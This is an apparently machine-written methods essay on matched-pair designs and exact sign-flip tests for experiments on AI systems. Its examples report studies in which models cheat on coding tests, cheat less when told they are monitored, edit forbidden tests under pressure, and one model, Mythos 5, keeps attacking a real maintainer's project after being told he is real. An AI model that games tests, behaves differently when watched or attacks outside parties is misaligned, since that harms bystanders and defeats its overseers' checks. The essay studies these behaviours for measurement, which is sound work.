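# Matched-Pair Experiments on AI Behaviour: Sequential Allocation and Exact Tests

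## The question, the matched pair and the exact test

A matched-pair experiment compares two conditions. The experimenter pairs similar units, tosses a coin within each pair to decide which one receives the treatment and which is the control, and studies the differences within pairs. Researchers in agriculture and medicine have long used this design. It also suits AI systems, because the people who build and run them keep changing small things, such as an instruction, a tool or a training step, and need to know whether behaviour changes too. How useful the design is to them depends on whether pairing makes an effect easier to detect, and on what problems arise when every observation comes from the same model.

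Suppose a company's AI agent works on coding tasks that arrive over several weeks. Each task starts an episode, which is one complete run of the agent from a fresh start to a scored outcome. The company worries about shortcuts, such as code that satisfies a particular test without solving the problem, and a reviewer scores every episode from 0 (no shortcuts) to 10. An engineer proposes adding one sentence to the agent's instructions, telling it that the company logs its actions, and the company wants to know whether the sentence lowers the score. Episodes with the sentence are the treatment and episodes without it are the control.

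Telling a model that it is being monitored might make it cheat less. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks whose visible tests no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat. The model cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. When its instructions included the words "This session is recorded.", it cheated on 6 of the same 60, and it solved the honest versions of the tasks about as often as before. In *Propensities Please* (2026), DeepSeek V3.1 cheated in 16% of its unmonitored attempts at five similar tasks and in none of its monitored attempts. On three other tasks, where it could copy stored answers into its code, it cheated in 39% of unmonitored attempts and 3% of monitored ones. These effects are large, but the tasks were chosen to tempt a model. In ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists, shortcuts are probably rarer and a change in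 their rate harder to detect.

### One week against the next

Comparing average scores from a week without the sentence and the next week with it is easy, but it can't show whether the sentence caused any change. If the mean score falls from 4.1 to 2.9, the cause may be the sentence, but it may also be an easier batch of tasks, an update to the model, a repaired test suite or a more lenient reviewer. Running a thousand episodes a week would measure the difference more precisely but would not show what caused it.

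A 1930 nutrition study had this problem. Scottish health officials gave milk to thousands of schoolchildren in Lanarkshire and weighed them in February and June. The statistician William Sealy Gosset, who wrote as "Student", noticed that the older children had gained suspiciously little weight, and guessed that they wore about a pound more clothing in February than in June. In *Student and the Lanarkshire milk experiment*, Senn (2022) concludes that researchers should compare treated and untreated children over the same months, because the change of clothes then affects both groups alike. For the coding agent, this means using both versions of the instructions during the same weeks.

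Human judgement is a poor way to decide which episodes get the sentence. The Lanarkshire teachers picked children by ballot or by alphabet, then swapped some of them where the groups looked uneven. This left the children without milk ahead at the start by about three months' growth in weight and four in height. Student suspected that the teachers had unconsciously favoured poorer children when giving out the milk. An engineer who adds the logging sentence to the tasks that look risky would likewise make the two groups differ before the test began.

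A fixed rotation takes the judgement out, but it can still produce a misleading result. Barbacki and Fisher (1936), in *A Test of the Supposed Precision of Systematic Arrangements*, took the yields of a field sown with a single variety of wheat and labelled its strips A, B, B, A, over and over, as if A and B were different varieties. The true difference was therefore zero, but the labels produced a difference of 1.745% of the mean yield, with an estimated standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.659%. An ordinary test would have called this difference significant. One field cannot show how often this happens, and R. A. Fisher had a stake in the result, since he was arguing with Student over such layouts. The more durable objection is that nothing in a fixed layout determines which estimate of error is right. Analysing the same strips two at a time instead of four gave a standard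 error of 0.897%.

A single coin toss to decide which week gets the sentence is not enough either. In his 1935 textbook *The Design of Experiments*, Fisher imagined one toss that puts all the plants of one kind on the west side of their pots and all the others on the east. The toss gives neither kind an advantage beforehand, but a draught in the greenhouse may then favour one side. Because it favours the same side in every pot, the variation between pots does not reveal it. Fisher's remedy was a separate toss for each pair. Any advantage of one position over the other, known or unknown, is then equally likely to count for or against the treatment, independently in each pair.

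### Two scores for every episode

Statisticians define "the sentence has an effect" using potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman introduced for agricultural experiments in 1923. Each episode *i* has two possible scores, Y*i*(1) with the sentence and Y*i*(0) without it. The effect on that episode is Y*i*(1) − Y*i*(0). The experimenter sees only one of these scores, so cannot observe the effect directly. Writing just two scores per episode assumes that an episode's result depends on its own instructions and not on any other episode's, an assumption that *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (Wilson, 2026) makes explicit.

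The sharp null hypothesis states that each episode would get the same score under any assignment, so Y*i*(1) = Y*i*(0) for every *i*. This is stricter than an average effect of zero, which would allow the sentence to help on some tasks and hurt on others. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) explains that the null is called "sharp" because it fills in every missing score. If the sentence changes nothing, an episode that scored 5 without it would have scored 5 with it, so the experimenter can work out what the data would have looked like under any other set of coin flips.

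Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may score 2 on a task today and 5 on the same task tomorrow. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, distinguish the natural randomness in the potential outcomes from the randomness the experimenter introduces through the assignment. A randomization test holds the outcomes fixed and relies only on the random assignment, so the luck of a particular run counts as part of the episode. The test also stays valid if the sentence changes the wording of a run but not the probability of each score, provided the runs do not influence one another.

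### Six pairs

Random assignment prevents systematic favouritism but doesn't guarantee that the two groups are alike. Kapelner and Krieger (2020), in *A Matching Procedure for Sequential Experiments*, point out that with 15 independent covariates (properties known before assignment, such as task type or length), the chance that at least one differs significantly between the groups is above 50%. In a matched design, the experimenter pairs similar tasks, such as two bug fixes of similar length in the same code base, and tosses a coin to decide which task gets which condition. The tasks in a pair should be as alike as possible, but Fisher stressed that different pairs may differ freely. An experiment can include both easy and hard pairs because tasks are compared only within their pair.

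Here are invented scores for six such pairs. The pair difference is the treated score minus the control score, so a negative difference means fewer shortcuts with the sentence.

| Pair | With the sentence | Without it | Pair difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | −4 |

The differences add up to −16. If the sharp null is true, one episode in pair 1 would have scored 2 and the other 5 whatever their instructions, and the coin only decided which of them carried the sentence. If it had landed the other way, the difference would have been +3. The same holds for every pair, so the six tosses could have produced 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of signs. Only one pattern gives −16, and only one gives +16, which is equally extreme in the other direction. The two-sided p-value, meaning the share of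 patterns at least as extreme as the observed one, is therefore 2/64, or 0.031.

If the sentence had affected none of the twelve episodes, the coin flips alone would have produced a result this lopsided about three times in a hundred, so the experimenter rejects the sharp null at the usual 5% level. The statistician Donald Rubin described this reasoning as a "stochastic proof by contradiction". The result makes it hard to believe that the sentence worked on none of the six pairs, but it does not show that it worked on all of them.

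With *n* pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ. For five pairs this is 2/32 = 0.0625, so no result from five pairs can reach the 5% level. Six pairs can reach it, but only if all six differences have the same sign. If pair 3 had been +1 instead of −1, the sum would have been −14, four of the 64 patterns would have been at least that extreme, and the p-value would have doubled to 0.0625.

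This calculation is the sign-flip test, the randomization test for matched pairs. *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies* (2017) sets out the general method, which also applies to other designs. The analyst lists the assignments the design could have made and their probabilities, chooses a statistic such as the mean difference, and finds how often it would be at least as extreme as the observed value. Only the assignment probabilities differ between designs. The test is exact, meaning its false-positive rate is at most the stated level for any sample size and any distribution of scores.

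That guarantee comes from the coin flips that assigned the treatment, not from the arithmetic. Someone could take old logs, pair each episode that had the sentence with a similar one that lacked it, flip the signs in the same way and get the same p-value of 0.031. Zhang and Zhao call this a quasi-randomization test. It is valid only if the episodes in each pair were interchangeable apart from their treatment, and a later reader could always find a difference that the analyst missed.

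Their example is an Australian trial in which six hospital wards lost certain weekend health services, one ward a month, in random order. The trial tested whether patients then stayed longer. Reshuffling the order of the wards, the only thing the trial had randomized, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.083 for the plain difference in means. Reshuffling the months of admission gave a p-value of 0.0000 to four decimal places. Adjusting for ward lowered the p-value from the ward reshuffling to 0.004, so an effect may well exist. But the p-value from reshuffling months relies on the assumption that patients from different months are interchangeable, which seasonal illness would violate.

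### From twins to arriving patients

Student criticized the Lanarkshire experiment, which had set out to follow 20,000 children, in a 1931 paper. He wrote that 50 pairs of identical twins would give more reliable results on the narrower question of raw against pasteurized milk, at perhaps 1–2% of the cost. A coin toss would decide which twin in each pair drank which milk. Student gave no calculation, but the essay *The Power of Twins* uses height data from the period to estimate that an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.083 inches would require 143 twin pairs or 11,128 unrelated children. The essay uses the formula for two separate groups; the paired formula would require only about half as many twins. However, 0.083 inches was the gain from milk over no milk, and the difference between two kinds of milk is presumably smaller, which would require more pairs. Fifty pairs looks optimistic,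 but using twins would still have made the experiment much smaller and cheaper.

He did not invent pairing, and Barbacki and Fisher noted that he had expressly disclaimed credit for it. Charles Darwin had already compared cross-fertilized with self-fertilized maize plants grown in the same pots, and Fisher used Darwin's 15 pairs to demonstrate the sign-flip test. The height differences, in eighths of an inch, summed to 314 in favour of crossing. Of the 32,768 possible sign patterns, 863 gave a sum of 314 or more and another 863 gave a sum of −314 or less, for a two-sided p-value of 5.267%. Student's *t* test, which assumes a normal distribution, gave a p-value just under 5% for the same data. Fisher took the agreement as reassurance about the *t* test, which he did not want to replace.

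Darwin's experiment is a poor example of the method. He did not assign the plants at random, which Fisher called the one flaw in his procedure, and according to *Fisher's randomization test and Darwin's data* the plants were not truly paired either. Fisher's priority is also disputed. Zhang and Zhao cite Patrick Onghena's argument that Fisher had not adopted the randomization model in his passage on Darwin's experiment. Fisher's wording gives this some support, because he described the seeds as random samples from identical populations. In 1937 B. L. Welch used potential outcomes to make clear that the test addresses the sharp null.

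Unless subjects come in natural pairs, as twins do, the experimenter has to match them. In 2004, Robert Greevy and colleagues showed that matching on many covariates at once before randomizing gives better balance and higher power, but their approach needs all the subjects to be present at the start. *Matching on-the-fly in Sequential Experiments for Higher Power and Efficiency* (Kapelner and Krieger, 2018) removes that requirement with a method the pair first published in 2014. In their illustration, Bob, aged 28, joins a drug trial and is assigned the pill by coin flip. Grace, who is 45 and has a very different build, is also assigned by coin flip. Then Joe arrives, close to Bob in age, height and weight, and receives the placebo because Bob got the pill. Subjects without a partner wait in a pool called the reservoir. The same method could suit coding tasks that come in over several weeks,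 with a bug fix from Monday waiting in the reservoir until a similar one arrives on Thursday.

### A subject that can be copied

A child cannot drink only raw milk and only pasteurized milk over the same four months, so Student turned to twins as the closest match he could find. Experimenters can match AI agents more closely, because they can restart an agent from the same state, so that it carries no memory from one episode to the next, and run two copies on the same task in the same hour. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment of this type on whether politeness changes the length of a model's answers. The researchers wrote a counterpart to each prompt with the politeness reversed, and sent both to GPT-4-Turbo simultaneously over separate connections.

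Even so, two copies do not reveal both potential outcomes of a single episode. Each run varies by chance, so the difference between them combines chance variation with the effect. Unlike Student, the experimenter can see how much scores vary by chance by running the same task twice under the same instructions. The coin toss is still needed because the two runs may differ in server, starting time or the order in which the reviewer reads them.

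Copying an agent makes it easy to run many episodes, but twelve episodes are not separate subjects in the way that twelve children with different genes and homes are. The episodes all come from the same trained model, so the result describes that model. Anything the runs share, such as a cache or a faulty tool, can also make their scores correlated.

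## Defining the treatment and the unit that is randomized

The sign-flip test recomputes the result as if the coin tosses had landed differently. To interpret its p-value, an experimenter has to know exactly what each toss changed and how much of the system's work it covered. Both are easy to get wrong with AI systems, because one sentence can change several things at once and one trained model can produce thousands of scores.

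### Changing one thing

The treatment is a sentence telling the coding agent that the company logs the agent's actions. If the control instructions leave that sentence out, the comparison measures the effect of adding it, which is what the company needs to know before doing so. To find out whether the mention of logging matters or whether any extra sentence would have the same effect, an engineer should instead give the control a neutral sentence of similar length, such as one about where the company keeps its documentation.

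A model may also infer more from a sentence than its author meant. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists this as a threat to experiments on language models, because when a researcher changes one variable in a prompt, the model may infer that related circumstances have changed too. An agent that reads about logging might conclude that the task is a test, or that the code is unusually important. Randomization does not remove such inferences, because they are part of the sentence's effect. The experiment therefore measures the effect of announcing the logging, which may differ from the effect of logging without telling the agent.

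Some experiments change several things on purpose. In *Fig*, Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026) built a system that takes a description of a behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, and modifies text games to give a model the opportunity to show it. Sixty of the modified games also had a matched control version. Five models each played both versions three times, for a total of 900 pairs, or 1,800 episodes. The two episodes in a pair had the same model, trial number and limit on decisions.

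One of the games is a sealed-bid auction in which the player has 100 coins to bid on three items. The control version rejects bids of 70, 70 and 0 because they add up to 140. The modified version checks each bid separately against the 100 coins, so it accepts these bids. The player in the modified version also learns about the altered rule and faces a scripted opponent instead of a model-driven one. The models tried to exploit the rule in 2 of 15 control episodes and 13 of 15 modified ones.

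Gu and colleagues state that this comparison measures "the full intervention", so it cannot separate the effects of the individual changes. The package of changes raised exploitation in this game, but this does not show that models exploit weak budget checks in general, because a model that had not been told about the weakness might never have noticed it. Across all the matched games, attempts at the target behaviour rose by an average of 10.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.2 to 18.1). This average has the same limitation, because the 60 games came from a set of 177, of which 168 combined more than one kind of change.

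A package can also hide effects that cancel out. In the games about covert coordination, attempts fell by 0.2 points. Some of these games gave the models both a new opportunity to coordinate secretly and an instruction not to, so that any coordination would count as covert. Gu and colleagues suspect that the instruction discouraged the models from using the opportunity.

To separate the effects of the three changes in the auction, an experimenter could switch each one on and off independently, which gives 2³ = 8 versions of the game. But some of these make little sense. For example, announcing a weak budget check while enforcing the strict one would deceive the player, and so would test something else. A simpler design would have two versions, each with the scripted opponent and an accurate description of its budget rule. The treatment is then the rule together with the knowledge of it, and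 a difference in opponents can't explain any difference in behaviour.

### Telling a model that the target is real

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model tried to plant malicious code in a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It had described its targets as "personas" who were part of the exercise. Would it have stopped if it had known they were real people?

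Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, turned this into an experiment. During long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers made such a summary of the work up to just before the model submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. The treatment was the number of clarifications in the summary, from 0 to 16 in steps of two, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of the nine levels, 225 for each model, and chose at random which clarifications to include.

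The original summary contained misleading words such as "persona" and "sim". The researchers replaced these with neutral wording in every replay, including the control replays with no clarifications, so removing the words could not explain a difference between levels.

Mythos 5 attacked just as often no matter how many clarifications it was given. With all 16, it attacked in 25 of 25 replays, which puts the true rate at 89% or more with 95% confidence. To check whether the model had overlooked the new information, Järviniemi and colleagues questioned it directly in separate runs. With about four or more clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays.

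The clarifications were also tested together. Some added facts, others removed details that the model had cited as signs of a simulation, and one was a statement that the attack would not bring the model closer to its goal. Combining them matters less here than in the auction, because all 16 gave the model reasons to stop. If the whole set did not lower the attack rate, one of them alone probably would not have either. This argument does not apply to the covert coordination games, because their changes worked in opposite directions.

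Every replay began at the same moment of the same incident, so the result describes only that situation. In the same team's wider test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. A new model version combines more changes than any other treatment. Anthropic's later models recognized far more often that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from this recognition.

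### What one toss decides

The unit is whatever a single coin toss assigns to a condition. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) defines it as the smallest entity that a researcher independently samples or manipulates. In a study of single replies, that can be one prompt. For the coding agent, it is one episode, even if the agent takes hundreds of actions. If the engineer sets the instructions once for a session of ten tasks, and the agent's memory carries over from task to task, the session is the unit and the engineer averages its ten scores into one. If the treatment is a tool that the engineer switches on for a whole server for an hour, everything the server runs in that hour is one unit.

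*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) randomizes individual steps within an episode. In one experiment, each time an agent handling customers' orders proposes a tool call, such as looking up an account or cancelling an order, a coin flip determines whether another model reviews the call first or the software executes it directly. In a second experiment, the model Qwen3.5 Flash has up to six attempts at a programming problem, and the tests for some of the problems contradict each other. After each of the first five failures, a coin flip determines whether the model receives a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules forbid. Both arms receive a message, so only the content differs.

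The hostile message raised the proportion of episodes that ended in a detected violation by 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 6.1) when it came after the first failure, and by 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9) when it came after the fifth. The model may become more susceptible to the message as it runs out of attempts, but the two intervals overlap, and the second estimate uses only episodes with five failures.

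The effect of a toss inside an episode depends on what happens in the rest of it. Sawarni and colleagues define the effect at decision *t* as

E[Y*t*(1; π) − Y*t*(0; π) | H*t*],

where Y is the final outcome, H*t* is everything recorded up to that decision, and π is the rule for all later interventions. In the figures above, π is more coin tossing. A model that received the neutral note after its first failure could still receive the hostile message after its second. The 3.3 points are therefore the effect of one early message in an episode where, on average, half of the later messages are hostile as well. The effect of a single message with no others to follow is a different quantity. Sawarni and colleagues estimate that too, but only with the help of a statistical model of how the effect varies between situations.

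The order-handling experiment produced 2,280 episodes, each with several tosses. Sawarni and colleagues treat the completed episode as the independent unit when they calculate uncertainty, because all the decisions in an episode share one history and one final outcome. More tosses within an episode therefore do not add independent observations.

Decision points are also hard to match in pairs. A review early in an episode can change which tool calls the agent proposes later, so the experimenter cannot pair the later calls in advance. For an exact test, the experimenter can make the treatment a rule, such as "review every cancellation", and toss one coin per episode. Sawarni and colleagues tried nine such rules on 456 new episodes each, and all nine had higher estimated success than never reviewing.

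### A training run counts once

The more common mistake is to choose a unit that is too small. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives the example of a researcher who draws 1,000 completions from one model and analyses them as 1,000 independent participants. Statisticians call this pseudoreplication. It is an error if the treatment acted on the model itself, but if instructions are assigned at random to each completion separately, the completions are legitimate units for a conclusion about that model.

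Suppose the company considers fine-tuning the model (training it further) on examples of agents that admit they could not solve a task, as a more lasting remedy for shortcuts. An engineer fine-tunes one copy of the model with these examples and one without, gives both copies the same 1,000 tasks, and finds mean shortcut scores of 2.1 and 2.6 with a tiny p-value. This is good evidence that the two models behave differently, and it is enough if the company only has to choose which of them to deploy. But the engineer applied the treatment only once, so the result does not show that the examples caused the difference.

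Training involves chance. A number called the seed starts the computer's random-number generator, which sets the order of the training data and the starting values of any newly added weights. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds therefore produce different models, and a thousand tasks may well detect the difference between those too. In a randomization test, the single coin toss that assigned the treatment could have fallen two ways, and both give a difference of the same size. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2¹ = 1, however many tasks the models attempt.

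Giving both runs the same seed does not solve this. Once the data differ, the runs diverge, and even an irrelevant change, such as swapping some ordinary examples for others, can shift the final behaviour. With one seed, the engineer cannot separate the effect of the examples' content from the disturbance that any change to the data would cause.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a training change *a* as

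τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) the outcome without it, and ψ the training recipe. They count the seeds as part of the recipe, so τ is the effect for one particular choice of seeds. A company that will retrain its model next month with new seeds needs the average of τ over seeds, and can estimate that only by training with several.

### How much the seed matters

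Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, measured how much such effects vary. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, using two seeds. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 sentences three times, and another model scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows the five models with a significant effect on at least one seed. A positive number means the insecure-code version was more misaligned than its control.

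| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 | +4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 | +1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (not significant) | +2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (not significant) | +2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (not significant) | +1.00 |

Only two of the 12 models showed a significant effect with both seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, the second seed doubled the estimate. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the estimate differed by 1.36 points between seeds, which is more than the effect in Qwen3-235B. Part of this difference comes from random variation in the sampled completions, and two seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. Still, a team that had trained Llama-3.1-70B once could have reported either no significant effect or a large one, depending on the seed.

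Other studies separate the variation due to retraining from the variation due to sampling. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds and found that the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator with 25 seeds and found that retraining moved the quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same model. Collecting more images per model made each model's score more precise but did not change the spread between models.

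A formula shows why. Suppose an experimenter trains *K* pairs of models, one treated and one control in each, and gives every model the same *m* prompts once. The variance of the mean pair difference is

σ²(training)/K + σ²(sampling)/(K·m),

where the first variance describes how the true difference changes from one pair of runs to the next, and the second describes the luck in the replies to a single prompt. More prompts shrink only the second term. With one pair and 1,000 prompts, the sampling term almost vanishes and the training term remains at full size. An ordinary test across prompts leaves the training term out, which is how it arrives at a tiny p-value.

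*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, ignoring any difference between two single runs that is smaller than 2.77 times the standard deviation between seeds. The factor is 1.96 × √2 because the difference between two independent runs has √2 times the standard deviation of one run, and it assumes a normal distribution. One fairness measure in speech recognition had a standard deviation of 0.108, which gave a threshold of 0.30. Using the rule requires an estimate of the standard deviation. The study trained six models to get one, and it describes the resulting numbers as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

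*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning (training by reward), accepts a single seed for measurements such as system speed, where repeated batches show how much the result varies, but not for a training gain of two percentage points. This distinction is sensible because variation within a run can show how precisely that run was measured but not where the next run would have ended up.

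### Pairs of training runs

The remedy is to train several models in each arm and pair them. For each of *K* seeds, the company trains one model with the honest-failure examples and one without, from the same starting model and for the same number of steps. The control run receives ordinary examples in the positions where the treated run receives honest-failure examples, so the order of the remaining data is the same. The company flips a coin to assign the two runs to time slots or machines, in case these differ. Every model then attempts the same tasks. The analyst averages each model's scores into one number, takes the difference within each pair, and applies the sign-flip test to the *K* differences.

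As with pairs of episodes, the p-value cannot fall below 2/2ᴷ, so reaching the 5% level takes at least six pairs, or twelve training runs. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) trained one model per condition, so it omitted formal inference. It recommends at least five seeds, but five would be one too few for this test.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses the design on a larger scale. It compares two network architectures for agents that navigate simulated maps. Both are trained on the same 30 seeds, so every comparison is within a seed. Each seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the agent's random choices during training. Three of the seeds came from a pilot, and a random-number generator produced the other 27 by a stated rule. A plan file listed all 30 in advance, so nobody could later discard one with an inconvenient result undetected.

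*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds, points out that such experiments are rare with large models because training is expensive. One way to reduce the cost is to train smaller models, but König and colleagues warn that this shifts the uncertainty to whether the effects carry over to full-size models, which only further experiments at that size can show. Another is to randomize within one training run, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whether each document enters the training data, and then testing whether the model has memorized it. This works when each outcome belongs to one document, but not for a general tendency such as taking shortcuts, because all the documents shape the same weights and no score belongs to any one of them.

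Different pairs can start from different models, as long as both runs within a pair start from the same one. Six open models with one pair each would also be enough. Rejecting the sharp null would then show that the examples changed the behaviour of at least one of the models.

### Fixing the outcome before the first run

A language model produces data so quickly that an experimenter can try dozens of outcomes and scoring rules in an afternoon and report the one that worked. *From Prompts to Constructs* lists this as a separate threat. The sign-flip test keeps its false-positive rate only if the experimenter chose the outcome without looking at the results.

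Reasonable outcome measures can give different results. Gu and colleagues scored whether the model attempted the behaviour in each game, whether it carried it out, and whether it achieved the intended result. Attempts rose by 10.9 points, and successes by 7.8 (95% interval 1.3 to 14.9). The interval for carrying it out ran from −0.2 to 15.2, so that outcome alone would give weaker evidence of an effect. Gu and colleagues had named attempts as their primary measure and written one scoring rubric per behaviour before selecting any games, so readers know to give the result for attempts the most weight.

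The wording of a question also matters. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked seven models whether the attack would harm a real person, six often attacked in situations where they said it would. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

An outcome must also be possible in both arms. In the auction, the exploit succeeded in 0 of 15 control episodes and 13 of 15 modified ones. But the control version enforces the total budget, which makes the exploit impossible, so the difference is largely due to the rules. Comparing attempts is fairer, because a rejected bid counts as an attempt in either version.

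For the coding agent, the written plan should define what each score from 0 to 10 means, with examples, and name the scorer. If the scorer is a model, the plan should fix its version and instructions, because judges differ. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave 100 completions to two models, the models' agreement was only moderate. The plan should also say how to score an episode that crashes. Before the reviewer reads each transcript, someone should delete the logging sentence and any remark by the agent that refers to it. A reviewer who can see which episodes had the sentence may score them more kindly, and the coin toss does not prevent this.

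## Choosing what to pair: the same prompt, similar prompts or arriving episodes

After settling the treatment, the unit and the outcome, the engineer chooses which two episodes to compare. The closest match is the same prompt run twice, once with the logging sentence and once without. If a prompt can run only once, the engineer can pair it with a similar one. If tasks arrive one at a time and must start immediately, the engineer has to form pairs as they arrive, which is called sequential matching.

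If the agent can do the same task twice from the same starting state, at a cost the company can bear and without one run affecting the other, the engineer should use the same prompt for both runs. If not, the engineer can pair similar tasks in advance when all of them are available before the first one has to start. Otherwise, the engineer has to match tasks as they arrive.

| What forms a pair | When to use it | Example | What the coin decides |
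|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt, run twice | The agent can repeat the task from the same state | A benchmark of 200 coding problems | Which of the two runs gets the sentence |
| Two similar prompts | Each task can run only once, and all are known in advance | A backlog of 60 bug reports, where the agent has to question the person who reported the bug | Which of the two tasks gets the sentence |
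| A new task and a similar earlier one | Each task can run only once and must start on arrival | Requests that staff send to the agent during the week | Whether the earlier task gets the sentence; the later one gets the opposite |

### Running the same prompt twice

Some prompts are much harder than others. Two runs of the same prompt share its difficulty, so subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing two models on the same questions. He calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra runs. The gain depends on how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated. Miller states that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance of the difference by a third, but according to his figures the reduction is a half.

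If every prompt runs both with and without the sentence, the engineer cannot randomize which prompts get it, but can still randomize the circumstances of each run. A run's place in the order, server, starting time and random seed make up its slot. For each prompt, the engineer prepares two slots, such as "first, server 1, seed 17" and "second, server 2, seed 42", and tosses a coin to decide which one gets the sentence. The sign-flip test is then exact for the same reason as before.

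Many evaluations skip this coin toss. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the same test items in correct English and with mistakes typical of learners. In one benchmark, a model must work out which person a pronoun refers to. In correct English, Llama 3.1 8B was 29.2 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit a gender stereotype than on sentences that contradict one. With learner errors added at a rate of about 30%, the gap grew to 34.4 points. The researchers tested such changes with a sign-flip calculation using 10,000 random sets of swaps, but they tossed coins only in the analysis.

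A test of this kind relies on a symmetry assumption. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which pairs training runs by seed, states that either the two results in a pair are exchangeable or the differences are independent and symmetric about zero. Marcuzzi and colleagues had good reason to expect this if the errors made no difference, because they controlled the conditions on their own computing cluster. An engineer using a commercial service has less reason to expect it if they always run the control first and the treatment ten minutes later. If the server is busier during the second run and this lowers the scores, the differences will tend to favour the control even if the sentence has no effect.

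Equal averages don't guarantee that the differences are symmetric around zero. Suppose the sentence lowers the shortcut score from 1 to 0 in nine episodes out of ten and raises it from 1 to 10 in the tenth. The average effect is zero, but with six pairs there is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that every difference is −1, which gives a p-value of 0.031. Tossing a coin for the slots doesn't change these numbers. It does make the test exact for the sharp null, but that null is false here because the sentence affects every episode.

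### Why the slot can matter

The same prompt can produce different answers on the same server even when the model always picks its most likely next word. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user neither sees nor controls. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this variation in batch size as the main reason repeated requests give different answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the answers. The problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering, because a rounding difference early on can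 lead to a different line of reasoning.

Random variation of this kind only adds noise, but a slot that is systematically better or worse can bias the comparison. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic confirmed technical faults had worsened Claude's answers between early August and early September 2025, and that it had taken too long to notice. One fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. A company that happened to send its treatment episodes through those servers would have measured the effect of the fault along with that of the treatment.

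Performance may also vary with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months. They attributed about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages to daily and weekly rhythms, with a total swing of 14% of the scoring scale. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the study used only one question and tested about 88 frequencies at the 5% level each. Six passed, when about four would have passed by chance. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran one task with GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend, and found fairly stable average results.

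A coin toss takes almost no effort, so the engineer can use one without knowing whether such rhythms exist. Making the two slots as alike as possible also helps. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of how agents maintain their memory, ran both arms of each comparison on the same machine and rotated the machines from one seed to the next. For the coding agent, the engineer could run both episodes on one server within the same hour and toss a coin to decide which goes first.

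### Giving both runs the same luck

Even in identical slots, two runs of the same prompt usually differ by chance. The experimenter can remove some of this variation by using the same random numbers in both runs.

Pairing runs by seed works well in simulations where a single seed controls everything. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a simulated government to set taxes for 100 households, with and without a universal basic income, and used the same 22 seeds for both versions. When the government's goal combined growth and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) by 0.039. The 95% interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027 in the paired analysis, but −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, when Sharma treated the same runs as unrelated. The correlations between the two versions were mostly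 above 0.9. Sharing seeds gains nothing if the correlation is zero and makes the estimate less precise if it is negative.

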